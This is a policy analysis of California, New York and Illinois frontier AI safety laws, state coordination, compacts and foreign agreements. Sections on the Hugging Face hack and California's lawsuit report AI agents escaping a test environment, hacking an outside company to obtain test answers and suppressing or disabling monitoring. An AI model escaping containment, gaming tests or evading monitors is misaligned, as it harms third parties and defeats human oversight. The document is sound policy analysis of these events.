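The audit covers compliance rather than safety itself. The auditor reports on whether the company has published what it must, avoided false statements and followed its own framework. A company with a minimal framework could pass. The auditor should still catch a company that publishes a detailed framework and ignores it, and neither California nor New York has a routine way to detect this.

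### How the laws came to match

Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, three months earlier, in June 2025, and the two differed considerably. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) explains that the New York bill defined the companies it covered by how much they spent on computing. The bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

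Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk reports that she signed it on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

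New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office with the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Matching California weakened the penalties in New York's law but gave companies more consistent rules.

Illinois legislators copied California more openly. One early bill, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took the title of California's law. It also proposed a public computing cluster, ILCompute, named after California's planned CalCompute. In February 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen included ILCompute in a second bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

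The duties in the enacted law do not include the cluster, but the law keeps much of California's wording. The two laws define a catastrophic risk in the same words and list the same ten topics for a safety framework in the same order.

Illinois seems to have borrowed from New York as well. Unlike California, both states require a large developer to file a disclosure statement with its contact details and, if it is privately held, its main owners. Both also charge large developers a share of the regulator's costs, which California does not.

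The three states got similar rules by copying, without a compact or even a memorandum, so there was no agreement for a court to strike down under the Compact Clause. But copying did not link their laws. Regulators in California and Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but not with another state's rule. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives. From 2027, a developer with a serious incident will have to report it separately to each of the three states.

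The states may also have trouble comparing the incident reports they receive. California's law lets officials pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Illinois's list is almost identical. Neither list mentions regulators in other states, and it's unclear whether "state agencies" could include them. A short amendment in each state would settle this and be more useful than another joint statement.

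### What OpenAI and Anthropic supported

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that the bill would legally require practices that leading developers already followed, though the company would have preferred a federal law. OpenAI opposed SB 53 until the Hugging Face hack. In Illinois, both companies supported SB 315 throughout its passage, according to a handout from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

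Large developers give up fairly little by supporting these laws. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently. A company that already does this work has a good reason to want its rivals to do it too, because rivals that skip it save time and money. The provisions on federal rules also suit developers, since a single national standard for incident reports could eventually replace several state ones.

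The Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs, reported that amendments to the Illinois bill responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how companies could protect confidential information. Legislators also delayed the main duties until 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

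None of this shows that the companies captured the law. Illinois still adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped from SB 53. But two leading developers' support is weak evidence that the rules are strict, because each company decides most of what its own framework requires.

### Powerful models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that raise a serious problem for all three laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If he counted operations as the laws do, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not legally "frontier models". Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

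That doesn't release Anthropic from the laws entirely, because some duties depend on which models the company has trained before and others on the particular model. Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, then a more capable one with 6 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 model makes the company a large frontier developer. In California it remains one, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, or started to. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", so a company that has stopped training frontier models could argue that the law no longer covers it.

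The company must still have a safety framework for its 2025 model. But it can release the better 2026 model without a transparency report, and can leave it out of the framework and its summaries of internal risks. If the 2026 model escapes control and injures someone, SB 53 and SB 315 encourage the company to report this as a critical safety incident but don't require it. An Illinois auditor would have little reason to examine the model.

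A company can choose to cover smaller models in its framework, and that promise might be enforceable. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". An attorney general could argue that this phrase covers the whole document. The company would reply that the law requires a framework only for frontier models.

California's whistleblower protections are the clearest exception. They cover dangers from any "foundation model", a term with no minimum computing power, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. An employee who assesses these risks could warn the attorney general about the 2026 model, and the company could not legally retaliate. The Illinois law, which was copied from California's, lacks this protection because it uses a single definition of catastrophic risk that covers only frontier models. It still protects employees who report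 a violation of the act.

A company that has never started training a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties under either law, however dangerous its models are. The threshold could therefore miss a new competitor with an unusually efficient training method.

Later training can bring a model back within the laws, because the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If the company in the example used another 5 × 10^25 operations to train its 2026 model further, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and it would become a frontier model. But the definition doesn't mention the computing power used in experiments that led to a better method.

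New York's original spending test would not have solved this, since training with fewer operations also tends to cost less. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions. It could lower the threshold, which would cover more small companies, or extend the duties to every capable model made by a large frontier developer. The second change would fit Anthropic's case better, but it would not cover a new company that trains capable models with fewer operations. The state could identify that company's models only by testing what they can do.

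### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had broken out of an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

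About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the test answers. They accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

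California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments and that it overlooked signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

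SB 53 was in force in July, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, which injured nobody. The closest category of reportable incident, deception of the developer, excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI and the state could dispute whether this test was designed to do that.

A later disclosure seems to fit the category better. Boone reports that OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

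The public can't check whether OpenAI reported either event, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year from January 2027.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53.

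The penalties he seeks also suggest that he is relying on the older laws. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, not the $1 million that SB 53 allows. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change how OpenAI operates. The two defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the court orders would matter more than the fines.

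Bonta may have chosen the older laws because SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, whereas a court can order a company to stop creating a public nuisance. Under the older laws, the state also does not have to prove that the experimental models passed 10^26 operations or that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident.

Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble breaches of SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and penalizes a large developer that does not follow its published framework. Bonta could use the act indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but he would have to show that the policies he says OpenAI ignored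 were part of its published framework.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The company may be right about its rivals, because METR, which evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Its rivals' practices would not excuse OpenAI if its public statements were misleading, but a ruling against it could force other developers to change how they run tests.

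California obtained some information without relying on SB 53. During the attorney general's investigation, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, of which it had publicly disclosed 27. The difference is the best evidence so far that SB 53 defines an incident too narrowly, although the 80 may include minor cases.

New York and Illinois could not have brought a case under their new frontier AI laws, since neither was in force. Their attorneys general also have older consumer protection laws, but California's case depends partly on OpenAI having its headquarters in San Francisco. Bonta's office had already helped oversee the company's corporate restructuring in 2025. Afterwards the state told OpenAI it had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit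 and presses on xAI investigation*.

### What California plans next

Besides SB 813, its law on independent verifiers, California has enacted AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws address the supply of qualified checkers, while Illinois created demand for them by requiring developers to hire one.

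The California and Illinois efforts could support each other. California is due to certify its first verifiers by 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. Illinois requires auditors to be technically competent and independent but doesn't require a particular license. An organization certified by California could therefore carry out an Illinois audit if it met those conditions, without any agreement between the two states.

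Newsom's September 2026 executive order told state agencies to speed up work on both laws and brought in a group of experts to recommend changes. An executive order can direct state officials, but it doesn't create new duties for developers.

The resulting report appeared on November 18. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report calls for state standards and compulsory independent testing, which would end SB 53's main principle that each company decides how to manage its own risks. According to the Governor of California, the standards would cover "all AI companies".

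Such broad coverage might also solve the threshold problem, but it could burden thousands of firms that pose no catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to decide which standards apply to which firms.

The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown would fill another gap, because SB 53 does not stop a developer from running a model it has reported as dangerous. The power would depend on the shutdown protocols the report also recommends. Without them, an order might come too late, particularly if agents had already copied themselves or gained access to outside computers.

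A cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to enforce. If the law covered only models that design their successors "without human input", as the governor's office puts it, a company could keep an engineer nominally in charge and argue that the cap didn't apply. Regulators would need a better measure, such as how much of the research AI does without detailed human review. The report also recommends more transparency about automated AI research. That would be a more realistic first step, because the state knows little about how much of this research developers do.

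None of these recommendations binds a developer yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with them.

### Developers with no office in the state

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained, and does not require the developer to have an office, a data center or even customers in California. But a court must have jurisdiction over a company before it can impose a penalty. Jurisdiction is simple to establish over OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco, and over a company in another state that sells to Californians. It is much harder to establish over a foreign company that only posts a model's weights on the internet.

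The New York and Illinois laws are more explicit. In New York, a large developer must file its disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois applies the same requirement to anything a large developer does with a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". A Texas company that sells access to customers in Chicago would almost certainly have to file. Like a carmaker under California's emission rules, it could avoid the requirement only by giving up those customers.

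Leakage is less of a problem for the current laws than it would be for a limit on training, because a developer that moved its office from San Francisco to Austin would still be covered as long as it kept selling in the three states. The laws mainly require developers to publish a framework, and a developer has little to gain by writing a different one for each state. People in the other 47 states can read the same document online, much as drivers elsewhere benefited when carmakers built every car to California's standard.

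The penalties are too small to force a company to comply if it is determined not to. Failing to file in Illinois costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to file. The law doesn't authorize the state to block access to an unregistered model. A well-known American company will probably file anyway, because its business customers would not want a supplier that openly breaks the law. A foreign company with no American customers or assets could ignore the fine unless Illinois persuaded a foreign court to enforce it.

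A shutdown order would have even less effect abroad. California could enforce one against a company in San Francisco by ordering its managers to act, even if the models ran on servers in another state. It could not do the same to a company in Beijing. If someone had already downloaded the weights, even an American developer could not obey the order completely.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The federal government could therefore weaken the law for a particular company through the terms of its contracts for that company's models.

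### Whether state agencies can judge what they receive

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles work such as preparing for wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires the office to review the reports but gives it no power to inspect a developer's systems or question its staff. Reviewers will learn little from a short statement that a model evaded its controls if they can't demand the logs.

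Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California Attorney General Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would help him build cases, usually after something has gone wrong. They would not do routine supervision for the emergency office.

New York has the strongest regulator of the three on paper. Its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and can write detailed rules without waiting for the legislature. Developers will pay for at least part of the office's work, making it less dependent on the state budget. The office still has to recruit people who understand frontier models, and the companies it supervises can pay them far more. Nobody can judge how well it works until it starts receiving reports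 in 2027.

Illinois also charges developers for its costs, but it relies on auditors for much of the expertise and may not see everything they find. The company keeps the full audit report and sends officials a version from which it can remove trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can request access to the report, but the same redactions apply. If the model is dangerous, the redactions could cover the most important parts of the report.

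The OpenAI case suggests that a company can withhold a great deal even from an attorney general with subpoena power. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative and says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the allegation is true, California went to court without the evidence it needed to understand most of the 80 incidents.

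## Joint positions of US governors, attorneys general and legislators

In autumn 2026, three groups of American state officials took joint positions on frontier AI. Five legislators appealed to developers in early September, 26 attorneys general wrote to Congress later that month, and the National Governors Association published principles in November. None of these documents is legally binding, so their effect depends mainly on what the officials do next.

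### The legislators' call for an agreed pace

On September 3, five state legislators asked all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties would verify that they kept to it. The framework is meant to hold back more capable models until research on safety and alignment (making models pursue what people intend) has overtaken them. The legislators were the lead sponsors of their states' frontier AI laws: Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois.

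New details of the Hugging Face hack prompted the appeal, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. OpenAI was also releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model with hacking ability that the company classes as "critical".

The legislators, the sponsors of three safety laws, wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see coordinated pacing as a replacement for government action.

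Developers can slow down without losing ground to their rivals only if they all do it together. But each company would then gain by cheating, so the legislators want outside verification. A verifier can only expose cheating, and the legislators did not propose any penalty, so a company that ignores them faces no consequence beyond bad publicity. They also did not define the pace or choose a verifier.

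Competition law is another obstacle. Rival developers that agree to delay their products could face an antitrust inquiry like the one carmakers faced after their deal with California. A letter from five legislators would not protect them, but a state statute might. Federal antitrust law does not reach private conduct that a state has clearly authorized and actively supervises, a doctrine known as state-action immunity. A state could therefore help developers by authorizing and supervising such an agreement, though it would need enough experts to do so.

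### The attorneys general's letter to Congress

Three weeks later, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses, calling on Congress to regulate frontier AI. Letitia James of New York led the group.

The attorneys general trusted the companies less than the legislators did. They wrote that developers might be able to prevent these harms but that "their incentives make it unlikely" (quoted in Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

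*Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) sets out the attorneys general's demands. They want experts in model safety to lead federal oversight of testing, and the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings. They say leaders who make critical safety decisions should be free from pressure to maximize profit, and they call for international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence. They ask Congress to leave state laws in force and let state officials enforce the federal protections.

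The last demand would greatly extend the states' enforcement power, because an attorney general in a state with no frontier AI law could sue a developer under the federal one.

Congress can ignore the letter, but the attorneys general can use their existing powers without its permission. They told Congress that they were "working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

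The group called itself bipartisan, but the only Republican signer that Connecticut Daily Intel names is Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa had written separately to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding that the company preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. Only Oklahoma signed both letters, so 40 attorneys general signed at least one. The same incident alarmed officials in both parties, but they asked for different things.

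State officials seem to find it easier to agree on keeping their own powers. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, a release from their national association, NAAG. But their positions differ on whether Congress should ever displace state laws. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that Congress could appropriately do so if the federal framework was robust and state attorneys general could enforce it. Colorado also signed the September letter, which asks Congress not to displace state laws at all.

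### The governors' principles

The governors took a more cautious position on November 22. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) presents the principles as a way to make state rules more consistent and to inform the incoming Congress. Democrats Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina led the work with Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah.

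*‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the governors' six principles. The governors assign responsibility for national and international risks from AI development to the federal government, but they want states to keep the power to protect residents and to govern how people and organizations use the technology. They believe safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks and rules should not favor large companies over small ones. They also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and want developers to report serious incidents.

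The governors named no specific consequence if Congress disregards the principles. According to *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), a critical article written for the conservative site Townhall, they warned only that they would judge any attempt at preemption against their association's existing Principles of Federalism.

The governors' division of labor is awkward for California, New York and Illinois, whose laws regulate AI developers and address catastrophic risks that would rarely stop at a state border. If Congress took the governors literally, it could conclude that all three laws belong on the federal side. The House draft from June makes a similar division. It would bar state laws on the development of models for three years but let states regulate their use. In Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium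 Policy* (2026), legislators from 42 states urged Congress to reject that provision. The governors probably did not mean to give up the three laws, since they also urged Congress to be careful about overriding states, but supporters of preemption could use their wording to argue for it.

The attorneys general also want Congress to act, but want states to have a role in policing both development and use. In November, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker also asked the incoming Congress for federal AI safety rules, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026), even though his state already has its own law.

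The legislators and governors disagree more deeply about speed. The legislators want developers to stop racing. The governors, working through the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, argue that the country will not win the race unless the public trusts AI. The governors' association seems unlikely to support a bill to slow development.

### Whether statements lead to bills and lawsuits

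Some see such statements only as signals, because they are easy to sign and commit nobody to a vote or a budget. Others see them as a first step toward common bills and joint lawsuits. The evidence is stronger for lawsuits than for bills.

The five legislators had made their laws similar before they signed anything together, so their statement seems to be more a result of their cooperation than the start of it.

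A bill on pacing may now follow. On December 4, California Senator Josh Becker announced legislation to make safety keep pace with innovation (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*). Becker did not sign the September statement, and his announcement does not mention it. Governors have also mostly acted alone. Sloan reported that the governors of California, Illinois, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia each issued executive orders or took other steps on AI in September.

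Joint pressure may have been more effective at stopping federal legislation than at getting it passed. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against an effort to block state AI laws after attorneys general and state lawmakers from both parties rallied against it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The vote does not prove that the states' campaign was decisive.

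Attorneys general have a longer record of following joint letters with lawsuits. In May 2021, 44 of them asked Mark Zuckerberg to drop a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook, now Meta, paused the project that September. In November, a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced a joint investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and other states sued separately in their own courts.

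The August letter to OpenAI resembles the first letter to Zuckerberg more than the September letter to Congress does. In it, the Republican attorneys general wrote to a company about specific conduct and demanded that it preserve records, a common step before litigation.

A joint case can also end in enforceable rules. In November 2022, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over claims that it had misled users about location tracking, and to explain its tracking more clearly. The states did not need a new statute or a compact. A similar settlement with an AI developer could set testing or reporting duties that each participating state could enforce. These duties would matter more than the money, since Google's payment was about half a day's revenue for its parent company, Alphabet.

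States can also continue a case after the federal government has settled, though they may gain little. In 1998, the Justice Department, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft for abusing its monopoly. When the department settled in 2001, nine states and the District held out for tougher terms. The judge rejected most of their requests a year later.

A multistate lawsuit over escaped AI agents is therefore plausible, particularly since every state has a consumer protection law that its attorney general can use. But California sued OpenAI alone in November. The states took 29 months to get from their first letter about Instagram to a joint lawsuit, long enough for a developer to release several generations of models. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

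### What an interstate compact would add

Unlike matching laws or a joint lawsuit, a compact would commit the states to one another. The legislators did not propose one, and there is none in the attorneys general's demands or in Stanciuc's summary of the governors' principles. Its likely contents must therefore be inferred from compacts on other subjects.

If California, New York and Illinois each enacted the same text creating a joint commission on frontier AI, a developer could send one incident report to the commission instead of three to separate agencies. The commission could certify auditors for all three states and employ its own specialists to check their work, so three agencies would no longer have to compete for the few people who understand frontier models. According to a social media post that Charles quotes, the four governors who led the November work acknowledged that government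 does not understand AI well enough to regulate it.

The commission could also act as a shared regulator, modeled on the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact. That compact's commission sets standards for products such as life insurance, and an insurer can get a policy approved there for sale across the member states. A developer might similarly submit one audit that every member would accept.

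The members could not drop their obligations at will. In *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951), the Supreme Court held West Virginia to a compact on Ohio River pollution after its auditor refused to pay the state's share of the costs. The Court ruled that one state could not decide for itself what the compact required.

How long a compact binds its member states depends on its text. In 1953, New York and New Jersey agreed to police their port through a joint commission, but their compact had no terms for withdrawal. New Jersey voted to withdraw in 2018, New York sued, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that New Jersey could leave. An AI compact would therefore need an explicit exit clause to restrict withdrawal. If the clause required two years' notice, a developer that threatened to leave California could not get the legislature to withdraw from the compact immediately.

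Compacts are slow to set up. Congress authorized talks on the Ohio River in 1936, and the states signed a compact in 1948. More recent compacts have moved faster but still took about three years to start operating. The first states joined the insurance compact in 2004, and its commission began taking filings in 2007. The medical license compact was drafted in 2014 and first used to license doctors in 2017. By contrast, Illinois enacted its version of California's frontier AI law within about ten months.

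The commitment would also make mistakes harder to correct. Many capable models already fall below the computing threshold in all three state laws, and if the threshold were part of a compact, every member would have to agree to change it. Moore told Sloan that parts of an AI order he signed in 2024 are "antiquated now", but a governor can replace an order in a day.

The states could let the commission update the rules itself, but that would make the compact more likely to need Congress's consent. State courts might also object. In 2020, Colorado's Supreme Court held that the legislature could not let the insurance commission override a Colorado statute through a compact that Congress had not approved.

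A narrower compact that covered only auditor certification and shared incident reports would avoid much of this trouble. The states would keep their own definitions and penalties, and the commission could not restrict what developers build.

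## Agreements with foreign governments and regulators

California could share AI incident reports or audits with a foreign government through a memorandum, without waiting for other states to join a compact. The state often signs memoranda with foreign governments, and by August 2025 it had partners in 27 countries under Governor Newsom (California Governor's Office, *California and Denmark sign new partnership on climate, technology efforts*, 2025). Its latest memoranda with European governments deal mainly with energy and climate, and none appears to cover the safety of frontier models.

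### The memorandum with Denmark

California Governor Gavin Newsom and Denmark's ambassador signed a memorandum in San Francisco on August 22, 2025. Officials expected the cooperation to focus largely on green energy, sustainability and AI, according to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech* (2025). Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, called it the most comprehensive agreement his country had made with an American state.

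The Governments of Denmark and California's *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025) uses the term "artificial intelligence" only once, in the preamble. There the two governments give priority to developing new technologies such as AI and recognize the need for a "safe, secure, and trustworthy digital future". The rest of the text does not cover frontier models, the companies that develop them, safety tests or incident reports.

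The memorandum comes closest to addressing frontier AI safety in a list of possible activities, which includes talks about technology governance, digital safety and cybersecurity. The list of subjects is open-ended, so officials could discuss SB 53, California's frontier AI law, without amending the memorandum. But Denmark's consulate in Silicon Valley and GO-Biz, California's business development office, are in charge of the action plan, and neither regulates AI developers.

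The memorandum is a "voluntary initiative" that creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Neither government's promises depend on the other keeping its own, and neither has to spend any money. The memorandum lasts five years, but either side can end it at any time by written notice and only has to try to give 60 days' warning. GO-Biz lists nine agreements between California and Danish bodies since 2017, so Denmark has evidently found them worth renewing.

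### The 2026 memoranda and the president's reaction

California's memorandum with Britain, signed in London on February 16, 2026, has similar legal terms, with 30 days' notice instead of 60. The UK Government's *UK–California memorandum of understanding* (2026) mentions AI twice, in the preamble and as a research topic alongside quantum technology and fusion. Both mentions concern innovation, and the second is listed under clean energy. Britain's energy department and California's Environmental Protection Agency run the cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has no role in it.

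The memoranda with Spain, Portugal and Poland seem to contain even less on AI. The Spanish one, from September 2026, covers clean energy, electrification, battery storage, carbon markets, methane and climate resilience, according to the Governor of California. Newsom announced the Portuguese one in November at the UN climate summit in Turkey, as one of several partnerships on clean energy, wildfires and climate (California Governor's Office, *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders*, 2026). He signed the Polish one in Warsaw the same week, and it covers energy, greenhouse gases, climate adaptation and carbon removal (California Governor's Office, *Following United Nations summit, Governor Newsom brings California’s climate work to Poland*, 2026).

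Foreign governments have signed memoranda on AI safety, but with other national governments. Australia and Britain agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI safety and security in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding* (2026). The US government also makes technology agreements, including the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology.

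Shortly after Newsom signed California's memorandum with Britain, President Trump told Politico that it was "inappropriate" for the governor to make such agreements and for Britain to deal with him, according to E&E News' *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal ‘inappropriate’*. The remark had no legal effect, and Spain, Portugal and Poland still signed memoranda later that year. No similar federal objection to those three has come to light.

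The federal response to an AI memorandum could be harsher. The administration has a political quarrel with California over climate, but it sees AI as a race the United States must win. It also has its own AI agreements to protect, and a state memorandum that contradicted one would be easier to challenge in court than California's carbon market was.

### How the privacy agency works with foreign regulators

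The closest working model for AI is the set of declarations of cooperation that the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which now calls itself CalPrivacy, has signed with its counterparts in France, South Korea and Britain. The CPPA enforces the state's consumer privacy law. Unlike the energy and business offices that run the memoranda, these agencies all supervise companies, often the same ones.

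The French declaration, signed in June 2024, provides for joint research on new technologies, exchanges of good practice and regular meetings (CPPA, 2024). France's regulator, the CNIL (2024), expected it to improve both agencies' understanding of those technologies. The Korean declaration of January 2025 goes further by also letting the agencies share their annual enforcement plans, so each can see which problems the other intends to pursue (CPPA, 2025).

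The ICO and CPPA's *Declaration of Cooperation*, the British text from April 2025, shows the limits most clearly. The two agencies may describe their investigative procedures and methods to each other, but the declaration does not cover the exchange of personal data. To share details of the victims of a data breach that affected both places, they might need a separate agreement. An agency that receives confidential information may not pass it on without the other's written consent, and this duty continues for five years after the declaration ends. Either agency can refuse a request "for any reason" and can leave on 30 days' notice.

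No joint investigation with any of the three foreign regulators appears to be public. CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) highlights one joint investigation, in which the agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut looked for businesses that ignored a browser signal telling websites not to sell a user's data. The agency also shares information with ten attorneys general's offices through the Consortium of Privacy Regulators.

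The domestic investigation was probably easier to organize because ignoring the signal is illegal in all three states. A declaration lets regulators talk, but they can bring parallel cases only when the same conduct is illegal in both jurisdictions. *The CPPA's evolving cooperation with DPAs, bodies around the world*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes California's foreign cooperation as more limited than that between the French and Korean regulators.

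The declarations may still have been useful. Regulators rarely publicize advice they receive from one another, and a small agency has much to learn. The CPPA had 54 positions and a budget of about $15.8 million in 2025. In 2022 it also became the second US organization admitted as a full voting member of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of data protection authorities.

In 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial law, went beyond cooperation and formally recognized California's privacy law as equivalent to its own (CPPA, 2025). Such a finding normally lets companies send personal data to the approved place without extra safeguards. The Centre made the finding under its own rules, so California did not have to give up any power in exchange.

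AI regulators could copy most of this, but SB 53 does not instruct California's Office of Emergency Services to work with regulators elsewhere. State law does instruct California's privacy agency to work with data protection authorities in other states and countries. SB 53 also leaves foreign governments off its list of who may receive incident reports.

### What the state laws and the EU Code both require

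California can also coordinate with the European Union without an agreement, by having similar rules. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing and following a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply even to companies that don't sign. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance.

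*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the Code with six state bills and two sets of voluntary commitments. It identifies four requirements common to all of them: a safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of each model's risks, and measures to reduce those risks. The table compares the three enacted state laws with the European rules in more detail.

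| | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the heaviest duties | More than 10^26 training operations, from companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | At least 10^25 training operations, plus smaller models that the AI Office designates |
| Safety framework | The developer publishes it | The developer sends it to the AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary |
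| Report on each new model | The developer publishes it | The developer sends it to the AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes, loss of control | Similar risks, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
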